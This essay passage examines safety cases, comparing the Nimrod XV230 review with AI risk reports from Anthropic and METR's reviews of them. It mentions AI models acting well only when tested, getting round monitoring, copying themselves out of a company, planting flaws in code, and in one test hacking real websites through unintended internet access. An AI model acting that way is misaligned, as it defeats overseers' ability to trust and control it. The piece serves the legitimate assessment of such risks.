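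A safety case should find this kind of danger. The people who compiled the Nimrod's had to list the serious hazards, estimate how likely and harmful each one was, and show that somebody had removed it or made the risk acceptable. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the aircraft company BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod compiled the safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. BAE listed and assessed the hazards, and the ministry's team dealt with those that remained.

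Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the main findings, including that BAE had rushed the safety case and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Haddon-Cave also found that BAE did not tell the ministry how many hazards were in these categories when it presented the work for acceptance in 2004, and that QinetiQ had not read BAE's reports.

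One entry, hazard H73, covered a fire in the compartment with the hot pipe. The ministry's team rated the risk "tolerable" based on an estimate that a fuel leak was improbable, meaning it might happen to one or two aircraft in the life of the whole fleet. After the accident, the RAF's board of inquiry checked the fault records and found about 40 fuel leaks a year. The rating may have followed from the estimate, but the estimate was badly wrong, and the people compiling the safety case could have checked it against the same records.

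Haddon-Cave thought they did not check because almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose a fleet has flown 400,000 hours (an invented figure) without a certain kind of fire. If such fires happened once in 133,000 hours on average, the chance of having none in that time would be e⁻³, or about 5%. The fleet would need to fly three million hours without such a fire to show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million hours.

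The assumption that the aircraft was safe also changed the purpose of the work. The team could treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork and complete it by writing "tolerable". UK AISI's debate sketch also has serious gaps, but it leaves them visible to readers.

### Whether the format is to blame

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases make this kind of mistake more likely. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence for that conclusion and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Engineers usually find hazards by assuming that a system is dangerous and working out how it could hurt someone. Leveson proposed that safety cases should likewise try to show that the system is *unsafe*. She also found little evidence that requiring safety cases had reduced accidents.

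Defenders of safety cases accept that the bias exists but think good practice can correct it. One remedy is to have an independent reviewer try to find flaws in the argument, and another is to look for counter-evidence while writing it. In a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call Assurance 2.0, the writers attach possible objections, or "defeaters", to each claim and record either why an objection fails or how much doubt it leaves. An obvious defeater for H73 was that fuel leaks might be common, and somebody would have had to check the fault records to answer it.

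The Nimrod safety case nominally had the first remedy, since QinetiQ was there to provide independent advice. But even an independent reviewer provides no challenge if it doesn't read the reports. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, though much shorter and renamed "risk cases". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists six principles for them, including that the people who run a system should write its case and that the case should be easy to understand.

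One bad safety case can't settle whether safety cases are a good method, because the same people might have been just as careless with any other method. But Leveson's objection is strongest when the people writing the safety case also want to use or sell the system, as AI companies do.

### Four kinds of argument

Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted safety cases to AI in 2024. They sorted the possible arguments by the reason why a system would not cause a catastrophe. Applied to the research agent, they look like this:

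| Argument | Claim about the agent | How it could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | It is not capable enough to sabotage research seriously | The tests missed something it can do |
| Control | It might try, but monitoring and limits on its permissions would stop it | It finds a way round them that testers did not |
| Trustworthiness | It could sabotage research, but it would not | It behaves well only when it recognises a test |
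| Deference | A more capable AI adviser, which people have good reason to trust, judges the agent safe | The adviser is mistaken in a way people cannot detect |

An inability argument is the simplest because ordinary capability tests can support it. Google DeepMind used one in its safety case for scheming. When UK AISI began working on safety cases in 2024, it thought capability tests were enough for the most severe risks, since existing models could not cause an irreversible loss of control. More capable models will eventually pass those tests, and developers will then have to rely on the other three arguments, which need evidence that is much harder to collect.

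That had begun to happen by August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic admitting that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

Clymer and colleagues also proposed something close to what Leveson had proposed. They recommended that a second team write a risk case, arguing that the system is dangerous, and that whoever makes the decision read it alongside the safety case.

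### Early reports and what reviewers found

Anthropic has published the longest series of arguments about its own systems. The series began with a pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) in which the company called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave the unredacted text to an internal team that stress-tests such arguments and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) welcomed the process but warned that its methods would not hold up against a company trying to game the review.

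In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed in a May review, but wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey about using the model. Its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

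A small survey is weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 people answered and none said yes. The share of all staff who would say yes could still be as high as 18%. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

METR also found a gap in the argument, which an accurate survey would not have fixed. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before then. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the argument also did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

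### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By its next report, in August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research to include acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions: Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

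Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

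METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and also said that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR could judge this because it had seen much more than the report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Scores for unreleased models were particularly useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that this explanation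 fails once the internal models are included.

The evidence was still uncertain. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Their main calculation used an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
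| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

These estimates are for October, three months after the period the August report covered, so they don't prove the report was wrong about July. The 1.97 figure is better evidence on that point because it came from Anthropic's own data for that period.

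"A factor of 2" can also be confusing because it could refer to the speed of individual work or of overall progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra's simple model suggests that this could fit with a doubling of overall progress, so a reviewer who mistook the first figure for the second would overstate progress sixfold. Suppose that better methods and growth in computing power had each supplied half of past progress. Doubling the total while computing power grew at the old rate would require methods to improve three times as fast, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. If finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, tripling the rate of discovery without more computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. This multiple rises over time because ideas become harder to find.

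The threshold was clear enough to apply, and Anthropic's private evidence broadly agreed with METR's. The main fault in the August report was therefore that Anthropic inferred a flat "not yet" from an uncertain estimate close to two. If, for illustration, there was a one-in-three chance that the real figure was above two, "not yet" was probably true but was a poor reason to ignore an early warning. "Not yet" also described only the present, while the threshold covers what the company expects. In early November, Cotra reports, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

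### An argument with eight claims

The same report contained a separate argument about misalignment. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from very low to low. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that an unknown and widespread form of misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company has considered enough ways for harm to happen.

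Mowshowitz (2026) went through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic divides the total risk into types of misalignment. For each type, it multiplies how likely it is, how much harm it would cause, and what fraction of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz agrees that the sum is correct by definition but doubts that anyone can estimate the factors.

The factors may also be related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that widespread hidden misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and that safeguards stop 90% of the resulting harm, leaving a risk of 0.1%. But misalignment stays hidden only if it has already got past the company's tests and monitoring. If safeguards that depend on the same monitoring would then stop only 20% of the harm, the remaining risk is 0.8%. Anthropic partly allowed for this by calling such harm only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated,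 and Mowshowitz thinks even that is too optimistic.

Anthropic acknowledged that several other claims would fail if models had strong covert abilities. Many tests for those abilities also rely on models behaving naturally when tested. The number of claims is therefore a poor guide to how much independent support the conclusion has.

Mowshowitz's strongest objection concerns Anthropic's list of eight ways harm could happen, such as a model copying itself out of the company or planting flaws in code. Anthropic argued that each was unlikely, but it prepared its defences with those eight in mind, so success against them is weak evidence about a ninth. Mowshowitz compares this to judging a model on questions it has trained on. Accidents don't have to fit the list, and the report excluded honest mistakes from this part of the argument. Yet in one of Anthropic's tests, a model had unintended access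 to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when problems at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

A similar failure affected Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to block help with making such weapons, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), they did not cover conversations with contractors until April 2026. Any argument that assumed the filters were running everywhere had a false premise for 11 months. As with the Nimrod's fuel leaks, somebody had to check what was happening, because the logic of the argument could not reveal the problem. Anthropic found the problem itself and disclosed it, which counts in favour of how it now writes these reports.

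### Reading the argument and seeing the data

Some faults are visible in the text. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could see without company records that its argument was narrower than its top claim. But even a careful reader of Anthropic's public sentence about a factor of two could not have known about the doubts in the private version.

METR's terms with Anthropic varied a great deal within a few weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal report. For a test of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a summary that Anthropic could edit.

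| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the misalignment argument, October | The internal report | Could block publication or redact any part, but did neither |
| Review of the argument about automated research, November | The private report, internal data and interviews | Could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had |
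| Test of Claude Mythos 5.2, November | The model and some company information | Could edit the summary, which METR then approved |

A company's power to block publication can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may avoid criticism that would put publication or future access at risk. There is no sign this happened in October, when METR said Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but did not alter any of METR's conclusions, though readers cannot verify this.

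The right to disclose redactions helped in November, when METR told readers in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Where it could, METR also described what kind of evidence was missing. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and withholding them may even be good for safety, but it also means nobody outside can check METR's judgement that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

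Reviewers can also write their own argument instead of checking the company's. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Because METR chose the question, a company could not narrow the assessment by leaving a danger off its own list. But METR could also overlook dangers, and it still depended on the companies for information.

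Haddon-Cave had much more freedom than METR. He worked for the government rather than for the companies he was investigating, and he published findings that named the organisations and individuals he held responsible. But his review appeared three years after the crash. METR's review came before any comparable disaster, but it was published on 5 November, 16 weeks after the 15 July cutoff for models covered by the August report. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier rate, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in about seven months.
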